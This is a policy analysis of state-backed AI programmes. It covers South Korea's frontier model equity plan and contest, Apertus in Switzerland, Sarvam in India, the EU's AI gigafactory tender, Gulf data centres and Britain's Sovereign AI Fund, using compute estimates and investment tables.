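The ministry will invest the money as equity, and private investors will add a corresponding amount. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the government wants the public to share in any returns, and that one option is to set up a company for the purpose. The ministry also had a political reason to choose equity. 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, reports that Bae told parliament the ministry had first meant to give the work to the two winners of the contest.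 Giving a chosen company ten thousand GPUs would have looked like favouritism, so the ministry switched from grants to equity and opened the programme to everyone.

At the same hearing, the opposition politician Park Jeong-ha described the plan as 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion won of private money, and worried that the government would press companies to contribute. On those figures the leverage ratio (total investment divided by public money) is 3.2, but the programme could create much less new investment than that implies. If LG or SK Telecom paid its share from money it would otherwise have spent on its own models, the programme would concentrate Korean AI investment without increasing it by that amount. That might still be worthwhile, since one large training run can achieve things that three small ones cannot.

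Ryu called equality with the best-funded US companies unrealistic and named China's top open models as the goal. This limit seems sensible given how much computation each kind of model requires. If a Vera Rubin GPU does 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, five times the rate in the earlier example, 10,000 of them would take more than nine months to repeat Grok 4's training and about two days to repeat DeepSeek-V3's. Chinese developers have advanced since DeepSeek-V3, so the programme's target will be higher by the time its machines are running.

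Critics doubt that the two programmes can coexist. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little reason to continue the older project (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The government answers that factories and offices often need a cheap, fast, specialised model. Timing is also a problem. The ministry planned to invite applications for the frontier programme in December but will not choose the contest's two winners until February 2027, so the teams have to prepare for one competition before they know the result of the other.

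### Did the contest add anything?

LG presented an earlier model, EXAONE 4.0, in July 2025, the month before the ministry selected any teams, so it would probably have kept building models without the contest. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on GPUs it had bought itself. State support may have helped these two companies build larger models, or build them sooner, without being the reason they decided to build them.

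State support is more likely to have made a difference for Motif. A small company would find it harder to rent hundreds of B200s, and Motif produced the best Korean model about six months after joining. Even so, it was skilled enough to win a place, so some of the work might have gone ahead with private money. The eliminated companies now offer a rough test. If Motif and Naver keep pace with the teams that still have state GPUs, the support was probably not decisive. If they fall behind, the support may have been decisive, but elimination itself could also have hurt them. Ryu concedes that it left "a stigma", which could drive away customers and investors.

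### Japan, Switzerland and India

Japan is spending more than Korea did on its first contest, and its aim is narrower. Its FRONTia project and the company Noetra concentrate on AI for robots and factories. The government may provide up to ¥1 trillion over five years, including ¥387.3 billion in the first. Spending that much early makes sense while the cost of staying near the frontier is rising, but it leaves an average of at most about ¥150 billion for each later year. Noetra also has 44 investors.

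A general index is a poor measure of such a project. The version of the Artificial Analysis index that gave K-EXAONE 22 points has nine tests, and none involves controlling a machine. Japan could fall far behind in chatbots and still lead in software for factory robots, where its manufacturers have data that American developers lack. Noetra's models should be compared with foreign models for robots, on tasks such as assembling parts that the robot has not handled before. If the investors choose Noetra's models over foreign ones for their own plants, that will be better evidence of the models' quality than the size of their investment.

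Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a public research project, in September 2025. They published the training data and code as well as the weights so that others could inspect the model completely. The training data covers more than a thousand languages, is about 40 per cent non-English, and excludes websites whose owners had objected to its use for training. The public input was mainly researchers' time and computing time on Alps, a national supercomputer.

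In its developers' tests, the larger version of Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, performed about as well as Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta had released in July 2024. When Apertus was released, it was more than a year behind a leading open-weight model and further behind the frontier. Its openness makes it useful to researchers but probably accounts for part of the gap, because the team gave up data that other developers use.

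In April 2025, India's government selected the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam to build a national language model that could handle speech and text in India's main languages, and gave it subsidised access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Sarvam's first large release after that, Sarvam-M, was adapted from a model by the French company Mistral, and critics in India asked why a national champion had not built its own. In February 2026, Sarvam presented two models built from scratch, the larger of which has 105 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active.

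The table applies the same rule to all three countries' models.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Grok 4's training, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ | 250 times as much |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 80 times as much |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | 700 times as much |

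Apertus took the most compute to train of the three models, partly because it uses all its parameters for every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model. It is not the most capable of them, however. The compute figures show how much each country was able or willing to put into one training run, and all three are far below the frontier.

The contrast between Sarvam-M and its successors also shows why it matters, when comparing countries, whether a model was adapted or trained from scratch. An adapted model can score higher than a from-scratch one because it starts from a better foundation, but most of the credit belongs to the original developer. Sarvam-M would not have qualified under Korea's rules, although the origin of its weights makes no difference to an Indian farmer who wants an answer in Marathi.

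### Success on other terms

Supporters of these projects can fairly reply that the frontier is the wrong standard. A national model might handle a local language better, keep confidential documents in the country or teach engineers a skill. These benefits are real, but each needs to be compared with the alternative, which is usually a free foreign open-weight model.

The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus, which makes it a useful test of whether a model behind the frontier can meet a government's needs. The cantonal government works in Italian, a minority language in Switzerland, and handles records that it may not want to send to an American cloud company. If the model works reliably for staff, its distance from the frontier hardly matters to them, because drafting letters and summarising files does not require a frontier model.

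Ticino's choice supports the case for a national model only if Apertus does something that other open-weight models do not. Confidentiality depends on where the model runs and who controls the machines, so a canton could protect its files equally well with a Chinese or French model on the same servers. Foreign developers also already cover Italian, a major European language. Apertus has a stronger case in Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers and little commercial value to a foreign company. Its other advantage is that officials can find out what data it was trained on, which matters to an administration that has to justify its tools to the public.

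A proper test would have the canton's staff rate the results from Apertus and two or three foreign open-weight models on the same documents, without knowing which model produced which, and would record how much each cost to run. If the staff preferred a foreign model, the canton's use of Apertus would be evidence of loyalty or caution more than of quality. Until someone runs such a comparison, adoption by one canton shows that Apertus is good enough to use, but its supporters need stronger evidence than that.

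South Korea will soon have a much larger test of the same kind. Its government has proposed 250 billion won for "AI for everyone", a free chatbot and set of AI agents built on Korean models. It chose consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to run the service and expects to rent about 2,000 B200 GPUs, enough for 10 million users a day. Because Koreans can already use foreign chatbots and the domestic one is free to try, repeat use will be much better evidence than sign-ups of whether local language and services make up for a weaker model.

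Public purchasing could also help. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, reports that Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, urged the state to become the first customer of Korean AI companies instead of building its own public chatbots. A company that has supplied a ministry finds it easier to win other customers. The risk is that officials buy a product because it is domestic, which would hide weaknesses that a market would have revealed.

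The strongest argument for these projects may be that they build skills, though this benefit is the hardest to measure. People who have trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can train the next one better, and Korea now has several teams of them. An industry official told Nam that the contest had enlarged the country's pool of talent. That would make the new frontier programme more likely to succeed than if Korea had started it in 2025. The benefit would last only if those engineers stay and the programme gives them enough computing power to practise on. Kim Ki-eung, who heads a national AI research centre, fears that the rush to catch up will leave too little for young researchers working on ideas that have no immediate use.

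## Does subsidised computing capacity attract frontier training?

Some governments pay for computing capacity and let others decide what to train on it. The EU plans to do this with its AI gigafactories by promising to buy computing time from private operators. Researchers have trained many useful models on Europe's public supercomputers, but none at the frontier. The Gulf states are putting state capital into sites much larger than the gigafactories. American companies will help to run these sites and will make most of the decisions about what runs on the largest ones.

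### How the gigafactory tender works

EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, opened the tender for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. It wants to select up to seven consortia, each of which will build and run one gigafactory. The EU and member states are to provide up to €10 billion, and EuroHPC predicts more than €20 billion of private investment (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

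None of the public money pays for construction directly. The law allowed EuroHPC either to contribute to the cost of the equipment or to promise to buy an equivalent amount of computing time, and it chose the second option, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Companies therefore have to finance the buildings and chips themselves, but guaranteed public purchases help them borrow, as Cohere's contract helps CoreWeave. If a site never opens, the public buyers keep their money.

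The EU can pay at most 17 per cent of the cost of each site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match the EU's purchases. The tender has separate lots for smaller and larger sites, and the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform sets out the terms.

| | Smaller sites (Lot 1) | Larger sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
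| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Advanced processors, first phase | At least as many as Europe's leading AI Factory has today | Up to twice as many |
| Advanced processors, second phase | At least three times as many | At least four times as many |

The EU's share for all seven sites is €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. The EU has committed only the first €1 billion. The rest depends on its next long-term budget, which it has yet to adopt and which starts in 2028. Even with matching money from member states, the first phase accounts for only €2 billion of the €10 billion.

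Europe's most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If JUPITER is the benchmark, a smaller site would need at least 72,000 chips by the end of the second phase, and a larger one at least 96,000. All seven sites together would have at least 576,000, about as many as Colossus 2 in Tennessee already has.

If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, 96,000 GPUs would take about five months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. The 24,000 GPUs at a smaller site in its first phase would take about 20 months. Newer chips would shorten both times, but frontier-scale training becomes practical mainly in the second phase, which has no budget yet.

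A single developer is also unlikely to get a whole site. Public purchases worth a third of the equipment cost would buy about a third of the computing time, or less once the price includes electricity and profit. Researchers, public bodies and companies from many countries will share that time. Even if one European developer received the entire public share of a larger site, the same run would take about 15 months, so the developer would have to rent more time commercially.

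### From 77 proposals to a delayed tender

In June 2025 the European Commission received 77 informal expressions of interest (76 by its first count) in building AI gigafactories, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. These committed nobody to invest. In December 2025 the plan was for five gigafactories and a formal call in about January or February, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality*. The call came about six months later than planned.

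Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. Three weeks earlier, the Commission had received none and moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is only weak evidence that companies had lost interest, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days. On 5 November, EuroHPC postponed the deadline for the smaller sites again, to 4 February 2027, but kept 3 December for the larger sites. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit money.

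The second delay therefore came from the public side. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time together, but signing it does not set aside any money. Portugal has offered up to €200 million for time at a proposed site in Sines, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reports a planned French contribution of €100 million, which would match the EU's first-phase money for one smaller site. *French consortium to bid for EU's AI datacentre fund* (Crellin and Marchandon, 2026) reports that AION, a French consortium, expects to spend €10 billion on the data centre for which it wants EU funding. Even the maximum EU contribution would cover only a tenth of that cost.

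Some bidders' plans also do not suit frontier training well. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a bid by Nokia, Telia and three other companies to spread one gigafactory across sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Power may be easier to find for several medium-sized sites than for one very large one, and the arrangement works well for serving models or running many small training jobs. In a single large training run, however, the GPUs have to exchange results constantly, and the Finnish and Latvian sites are about 800 kilometres apart. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, so splitting a run is possible, but a developer would need very fast links between the sites.

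EuroHPC expects the gigafactories to start operating within 18 months of selection. If it chooses the winners in early 2027, the first could open in the second half of 2028. The smaller sites may take longer because their deadline is later.

### Working out the additionality

Of the €30 billion announced, €10 billion is public money, so the leverage ratio (total investment divided by public investment) is 3. Only the part of the €30 billion that companies and governments would not have invested anyway is additional.

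| Investment without the programme | Additionality | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | (30 − 0) ÷ 10 = 3 | All the private investment is new |
| €10 billion | (30 − 10) ÷ 10 = 2 | Half the private investment is new |
| €20 billion | (30 − 20) ÷ 10 = 1 | Companies would have invested their €20 billion anyway |

However, governments will spend the public money on computing time, so it is not clear that it should count as investment. The EU's €5 billion is 17 per cent of about €29 billion. If the equipment costs that much, companies will have to raise nearly all of the €30 billion themselves and recover a third of it from public customers. If they build only €20 billion of data centres and recover half of that from public payments, total investment is €20 billion and the leverage ratio is 2. The three results then become 2, 1 and 0, and in the worst case the programme adds no investment.

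If EuroHPC publishes the bid scores, the consortia that narrowly lose could provide the best evidence of what the winners would have done without the public contract. If the losers still build data centres of similar size, the winners would probably have done so too. If the losers give up, the contract was probably decisive, although they might also have given up because the winners took chips and grid connections they needed.

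The winners' records could also help show whether they needed the public contract. A company that had ordered chips, secured power and signed up customers before the award probably did not. Loan agreements could show whether banks had required the contract before lending. The selection rules may favour companies that need the least help, because bidders have to demonstrate demand, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts. This requirement makes governments less likely to support a data centre that sits empty, but more likely to support one that would have been built anyway.

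Companies' recent deals and commitments suggest that the €0 case is unrealistic. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, two months after Microsoft agreed to a multi-billion-dollar deal to use some of the GPU capacity Mistral is building in Europe, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). SoftBank alone has committed €45 billion in France, more than twice the private investment that EuroHPC hopes for across the EU. Private investors will pay for large European data centres without a gigafactory contract, so an additionality between 1 and 2 seems more likely than 3, even if the whole €30 billion counts as investment.

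The programme could do better if it is judged by who gets computing time. A data centre built for Microsoft does not give a university in Lisbon or a start-up in Riga any computing time. If the gigafactories do, most of those GPU hours may be ones that such users would not otherwise have had, even if total investment in European data centres hardly changes.

### What researchers have trained on Europe's public machines

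EuroHPC has given universities and companies subsidised time on its existing supercomputers, several of which are now part of the AI Factories. In December 2025, a consortium of universities and companies that builds open models for European languages received more than 10 million GPU hours on four of these machines (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). In an earlier competition, EuroHPC gave four small companies a total of 8 million GPU hours. One of them, the Latvian company Tilde, used its share to train a model for smaller European languages.

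The table lists some of the language models trained on these machines, several of them before the AI Factories existed. The FLOP figures are estimates that apply the usual rule for training compute to the developers' own parameter and token counts.

| Model | Developer | Machine | FLOP | Grok 4's training, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B (one of two copies) | Allen Institute for AI, United States | LUMI, Finland | 8 × 10²² | 6,000 times as much |
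| Poro 34B | Silo AI and the University of Turku, Finland | LUMI, Finland | 2 × 10²³ | 2,500 times as much |
| EuroLLM-9B | European universities and companies | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 2.2 × 10²³ | 2,300 times as much |
| TildeOpen 30B | Tilde, Latvia | LUMI, Finland | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1,400 times as much |

All four took less computing than South Korea's A.X K1. The shortage of GPU hours explains only part of their distance from the frontier. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million GPU hours for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, so the OpenEuroLLM award would in principle be enough for three such runs. But the award covers four machines with different chips, some slower than DeepSeek's, and the consortium also needs computing time for experiments. Even so, a team with DeepSeek's skills could probably get much closer to the frontier with 10 million hours than any public European project has.

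Mistral's history is the best argument for public capacity as a starting point, although the company would probably have trained its first model without it. When Mistral released that model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, it was five months old and thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy. But it had already raised about €105 million and was also using machines from CoreWeave. It now builds its own data centres.

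A developer close to the frontier has good reasons to leave shared machines. It needs thousands of GPUs for months at a time, often at short notice, and wants to keep its methods secret. EuroHPC allocates computing time mostly through competitive calls and has to serve scientists in many fields. This works well for a research facility but is awkward for a company that may want to restart a large training run the next day.

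It is harder to establish how fully AI developers use the machines, because the awards record hours granted rather than hours used. Even a high utilisation rate would not reveal much about frontier AI, since a supercomputer can be busy with other work, such as climate simulations. The most useful figures would be the share of hours spent training AI models and the size of the largest single run.

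EuroHPC's announcements are not a reliable guide to computing capacity. Its July press release counted Alice Recoque, a French supercomputer, among the systems already deployed, but EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives 2027 as the machine's expected arrival date. The latter also places JUPITER among the ten most powerful systems in the TOP500 ranking, but this ranking is based on a test of scientific calculation, and many private AI clusters are never entered in it.

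The EU's auditors have not yet assessed what the AI Factories have achieved. heise online's *EU Court of Auditors* reported that the auditors' 2024 review found the EU had failed to speed up AI investment, but the review came too early to judge the AI Factories. The European Court of Auditors' *Indicative timetable of publication of reports from January 2026 to December 2026* (2026) includes a yearly audit of EuroHPC and similar bodies, which checks whether their accounts are reliable and their transactions legal, but not what anyone achieved with the computing time. Neither the timetable nor a later list of the Court's publications includes a special report on the AI Factories.

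Two newer projects would concentrate more computing on fewer users. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the Commission launched in February 2026, will fund a single project to train a frontier model, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). On 2 December, seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, launched the European Future AI Initiative, a research laboratory that will combine public computing capacity with private money, as Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced. Private backers have promised it €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

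Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated news summary, puts the new laboratory's computing time at 100 million GPU hours a year. If that is right, the laboratory will have the equivalent of about 11,400 GPUs running all year. At $2.40 an hour, the time would be worth $240 million a year, more than the private backers' average contribution of €160 million. A run the size of Grok 4's would still take about three and a half years at the speed assumed earlier. But the laboratory's purpose is to study new kinds of AI model, such as models of the physical world, and it could do that without such a run.

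### What the Gulf's data centres are for

The Gulf states have planned on a larger scale from the beginning. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group with close ties to the state, is building the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. When the partners announced the project in May 2025, they expected to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per GPU, that first stage could power 100,000 to 133,000 GPUs, more than a larger EU gigafactory must have by the end of its second phase.

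Stargate UAE could be used both to train models and to serve them to users, but the plans suggest that serving is the main purpose. In its announcement, OpenAI emphasised that the site could provide computing within a 2,000-mile radius, where up to half of the world's population lives. Being close to users helps when serving a model but makes no difference to training it. The US government also expected American companies to run the data centres and sell cloud services across the region.

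Microsoft has been more specific about its own GPUs in the UAE, which it imported under US licences. In November 2025 it said it used them to give customers access to its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Microsoft was describing its own business, but it has little reason to hide any training there. However, the same GPUs can usually both train and serve models, so a site that now serves models could later be used to train one.

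Saudi Arabia has followed a similar path through Humain, an AI company that its sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. That November, Humain and xAI announced plans for a data centre of about 500 megawatts in the kingdom and an agreement to offer xAI's Grok models there. Offering Grok to Saudi users only involves running the models, and the announcement did not commit xAI to training its next model in the country. Humain also develops the ALLaM family of Arabic models, so some Saudi computing does go to training that a Saudi company controls, though these models are far from the frontier.

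The UAE and Saudi Arabia depend on US permission for their chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, if they met security and reporting requirements. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage. To fill the site, G42 would need further licences, or American operators with their own licences.

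The UAE's May 2025 agreement with the United States also requires it to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If both sides keep to this, the UAE's share of the world's computing capacity would still rise, but the deal would not shrink the American lead in gigawatts.

The Gulf programmes have probably affected where data centres go, because they offer power, land and capital together at a time when developers are short of power. It is much less clear that they have moved any frontier training. A developer can serve customers in Asia and Africa from Gulf sites and keep its American machines free for training. Gulf investment would then help the developer train larger models in the United States.

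### Hosting compute and deciding what to train

A country can host a supercomputer while an organisation in another country decides what to train on it. In 2023, the Emirati company G42 and its partners trained Jais, an Arabic and English language model, on a supercomputer that the American company Cerebras had built for G42 in California. G42 chose the model, the language and the data. Europe was the host when the Allen Institute trained an American model on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland.

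| Computer | Location | Who decides what to train |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC supercomputers | EU countries | Research teams and companies, after EuroHPC awards them time |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | EU countries | Public users for the time that governments buy; commercial customers for the rest |
| Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi | Mainly OpenAI and other customers of the American operators |
| G42's Cerebras machine | California | G42 and its partners |

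The gigafactories could end up closer to the Gulf model than their purpose suggests. The tender rules let hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, act as anchor customers. If European customers cannot fill a €4–5 billion data centre in its first years, it will need other customers, and the companies with enough demand are mostly American. Open Future points out that hyperscalers may keep control over the capacity they rent, and that the site's sovereignty conditions may not apply to the services they offer. However, the rules require bidders that rely on a few large customers to present a plan, with deadlines, for finding others.

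A government that hosts a computing site has some influence over the operator because it can tax the site, set the price of electricity or refuse permission for an extension. It cannot use these powers to make the operator train a particular model there, and hosting gives it no claim to the trained parameters. Its influence weakens as the chips age, because the operator will soon need new ones and can put them in another country.

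A government that wants more control has to write it into the contract, for instance by reserving a large, uninterrupted block of GPUs for domestic developers. President Macron has proposed something similar for Europe. He wants 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years, and favours reserving part of Europe's computing capacity for European companies (Njeh, 2026, *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*). Macron argued that this would allow Mistral to stay in the competition or even go further.

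One gigawatt could power at least 500,000 GPUs, enough for a training run at today's frontier if one developer could use most of them. But someone would have to pay to keep them available for training, and Mistral's deal with Microsoft suggests that even a European developer with its own machines may earn more by renting them to an American company than by training its next model on them.

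## Can public equity keep AI companies at home?

A government can buy part of an AI developer to gain more say over it than a computing contract would give. Britain has done this since April 2026 through the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million government venture fund. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told parliament that the fund would invest in strategically significant British companies, "anchoring them here". In most deals with a published round size, private investors put in far more than the fund did, and a small shareholder has little power to keep a company in the country.

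### What the fund offers

The fund has given several figures for the size of its investments. Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups* home page gives £1 million to £10 million, while its search-engine description gives £1 million to £20 million. The fund's chair, James Wise, spoke of £5 million to £10 million each for 40 to 50 companies, according to the start-up news site 150sec. That would total £200 million to £500 million.

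The upper end looks out of reach because the £500 million also has to cover other support, including research funding (Narayan, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). The government has opened a £100 million scheme to buy research and development from AI start-ups. It also plans up to $215 million (about £160 million) in grants for datasets and automated laboratories (International Trade Administration, *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, 2026). If both come out of the £500 million, about £240 million is left for everything else.

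Companies can also get up to a million GPU hours on the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers. At $2.40 an hour, that is worth $2.4 million. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, it would allow a training run of about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 took about 350 times as much. Demand is still high. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU hours. Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 GPUs, could not supply that many hours in a year.

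The rest of the offer is help that only a state can give. For example, *Sovereign AI Unit opens for business* (Kaura, 2026) lists one-day visa decisions among the launch terms. Some companies give the fund a right of first refusal on future investments in return for computing time.

An investment committee makes most of the fund's decisions, using powers delegated by the board of British Technology Investments, a state-owned company. The government will judge the fund partly on whether it grows companies, anchors them in the UK and mobilises private capital, according to Narayan's answer on the fund's governance. The fund assesses technical merit, commercial potential and strategic relevance, a spokesman said in EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026). The fund has set no target for how many companies train their models in Britain.

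### Early backer or one of many?

By early December 2026 the fund had bought shares in at least eight companies. A ninth, Tendrils, has had support from the fund or from the state-owned British Business Bank, but the government has not made clear which of them invested.

The first investment was in Callosum, a Cambridge University spin-out whose software runs AI models across different types of chip. The state invested early and provided computing time as well as cash, so it may have made a difference. The size of its investment is undisclosed, as in every other deal.

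Ineffable Intelligence followed on 27 April. Its founder, David Silver, led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go. Ineffable wants to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human data. The British Business Bank made a separate investment, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. The state again invested early, but a founder with Silver's record would have had little trouble finding other investors.

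Ineffable matters most for where frontier AI is developed, because it is the only one of the eight trying to build a new kind of general-purpose AI. If it succeeds, Britain will gain a frontier developer that Google does not own. But Silver was already working in London, so part of the company's research will have moved from one London employer to another.

Isomorphic Labs, the third company, uses AI to design drugs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, founded it within Google's parent company, Alphabet, and it had raised $600 million in 2025. The state was not an early investor, and its investment is unlikely to determine whether the company stays in the country. The fund also lists CuspAI, which uses AI to design materials.

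For the other four, the government has published enough about each round to put an upper limit on the state's contribution. The figures in the last column are based on an assumed investment of £10 million, the top of the typical range.

| Company | Announced in 2026 | Round | Raised before | £10 million as a share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLIX (AI chips) | August | Nine figures | At least $220 million | 13% at most |
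| Potential Sciences (chemistry) | November | Eight figures | Not stated | 10% or more |
| Fractile (AI chips) | November | Over £500 million | At least £165 million | Under 2% |
| Agon (defence AI) | November | $70 million | $30 million | About 19% |

Fractile is the clearest case of the state as one investor among many. Its round was larger than the entire fund and valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The private investors included Alphabet's CapitalG. At a £5 billion valuation, the state's £10 million buys 0.2 per cent of the company. If Fractile had more willing investors than it needed, that money replaced private investment rather than adding to it.

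Agon is harder to judge. It builds simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI, and raised its $70 million from several venture firms, the fund and another state investor, the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (Wraight, 2026) notes that the state's contribution was undisclosed. Even a small contribution could have attracted private investors, because the British state is also a likely customer and its buying shares suggests that it may later place orders.

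Potential Sciences is the most likely of the four to have needed state support. It was raising its first large round and also received time on public supercomputers. But at least seven other investment firms took part in the round.

The state's orders probably matter more to the chip companies than its equity stakes. In December the government announced contracts worth £146.8 million for Fractile, OLIX and a third British firm, Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). The average contract, £49 million, is about five times the largest equity investment the state typically makes. A young chip company can show such an order to lenders and other customers. But Fractile and OLIX had already raised hundreds of millions between them, so the contracts can't have attracted those investors unless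 they expected the orders.

### The £1.1 billion plan

The contracts are part of the AI Hardware Plan, which the UK government published on 8 June 2026. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* and others call it the AI sovereignty plan.

| Part of the plan | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer, due in 2030 | £750 million, including £400 million for specialised chips |
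| Venture fund led by the American firm Playground Global | Up to £150 million from the British Business Bank |
| Hardware innovation | £120 million |
| Skills | £80 million |
| Hardware security research | £18 million |
| Total | £1,118 million |

The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) also lists the Sovereign AI Fund as one of its instruments, but the costed items total £1.1 billion without it, so the fund's £500 million is on top of that sum. The plan describes the £1.1 billion as "public and private investment", although all the items in the table appear to be public.

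The fund and the plan are meant to work together. The fund buys shares in chip companies, public laboratories test the chips, and the government buys some for its own supercomputer. Most of the chips are for inference, which means running finished models. The plan is also meant to attract large cloud companies and frontier laboratories as customers. If Fractile succeeds, Britain could earn a good deal from frontier AI and gain some bargaining power over those who depend on its chips. But the chips would go to the customers' data centres, most of which are in the United States.

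### Small sums, announced often

The £500 million fund equals about eight hours of the combined investment that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026. In *From strategy to spend* (2026), the law firm CMS made a similar comparison with other governments' programmes, but approved of the fund's focus on shared needs such as data and computing power.

According to Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a record of a House of Lords debate, the government replies that it never meant the fund to replace foreign suppliers or make Britain self-sufficient. The fund also looks for new designs that need less computing than today's models, and expects early investment to have an outsized effect. This strategy is reasonable for Callosum or Potential Sciences, but it doesn't explain why the fund bought into Fractile at a £5 billion valuation, when it was too late to invest early.

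The complaint that ministers announce the same money repeatedly is partly right. In June 2025, a £2 billion allocation for AI included a new Sovereign AI Unit, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025*. City AM's *Autumn Budget* put the unit's budget at £500 million that November. In March 2026, the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices* described a "record package" for AI and quantum technology that included a £500 million fund, which the government launched a month later. These were stages in setting up one fund, but anyone adding up the headlines would count the £500 million three times.

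The hardware plan also includes money committed earlier. Only £45 million of the £80 million for skills was new, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* (2026), and £100 million of the commitment to buy chips dated from the previous November. The government disclosed both facts in June.

The government was less careful in December, when the Cabinet Office's progress report, *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), counted the chip contracts as money "delivered". In June it had defined such contracts as commitments to buy products that are not yet commercially developed. The government has promised this money, but there is no sign that it has paid all of it.

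The fund's current size is also unclear. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £60 million for it. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) put the same Budget's increase at £140 million. The fund should therefore have either £560 million or £640 million, and neither announcement explains the difference.

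### Conflicts of interest

A state venture fund needs people who know the industry, and such people often have ties to companies it might back. The chair is a partner at the venture firm Balderton Capital. The managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, is also a venture capitalist and a daughter-in-law of the former prime minister Tony Blair. In May 2026 a member of parliament asked how the government would handle any conflicts of interest she might have.

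Narayan answered that ministers had no part in Ashman's appointment, that over 60 candidates had competed, and that Ashman withdraws from decisions where her interests might conflict. The fund, Sovereign AI, published much the same account in its *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026). Neither document shows that a personal interest affected an investment, but outsiders cannot check whether the withdrawal rule works because neither names her interests or the decisions she has stayed out of. This matters more than usual because Ashman chairs the investment committee. Another member had asked about the chair's role in approving investments, and the minister did not mention it in reply.

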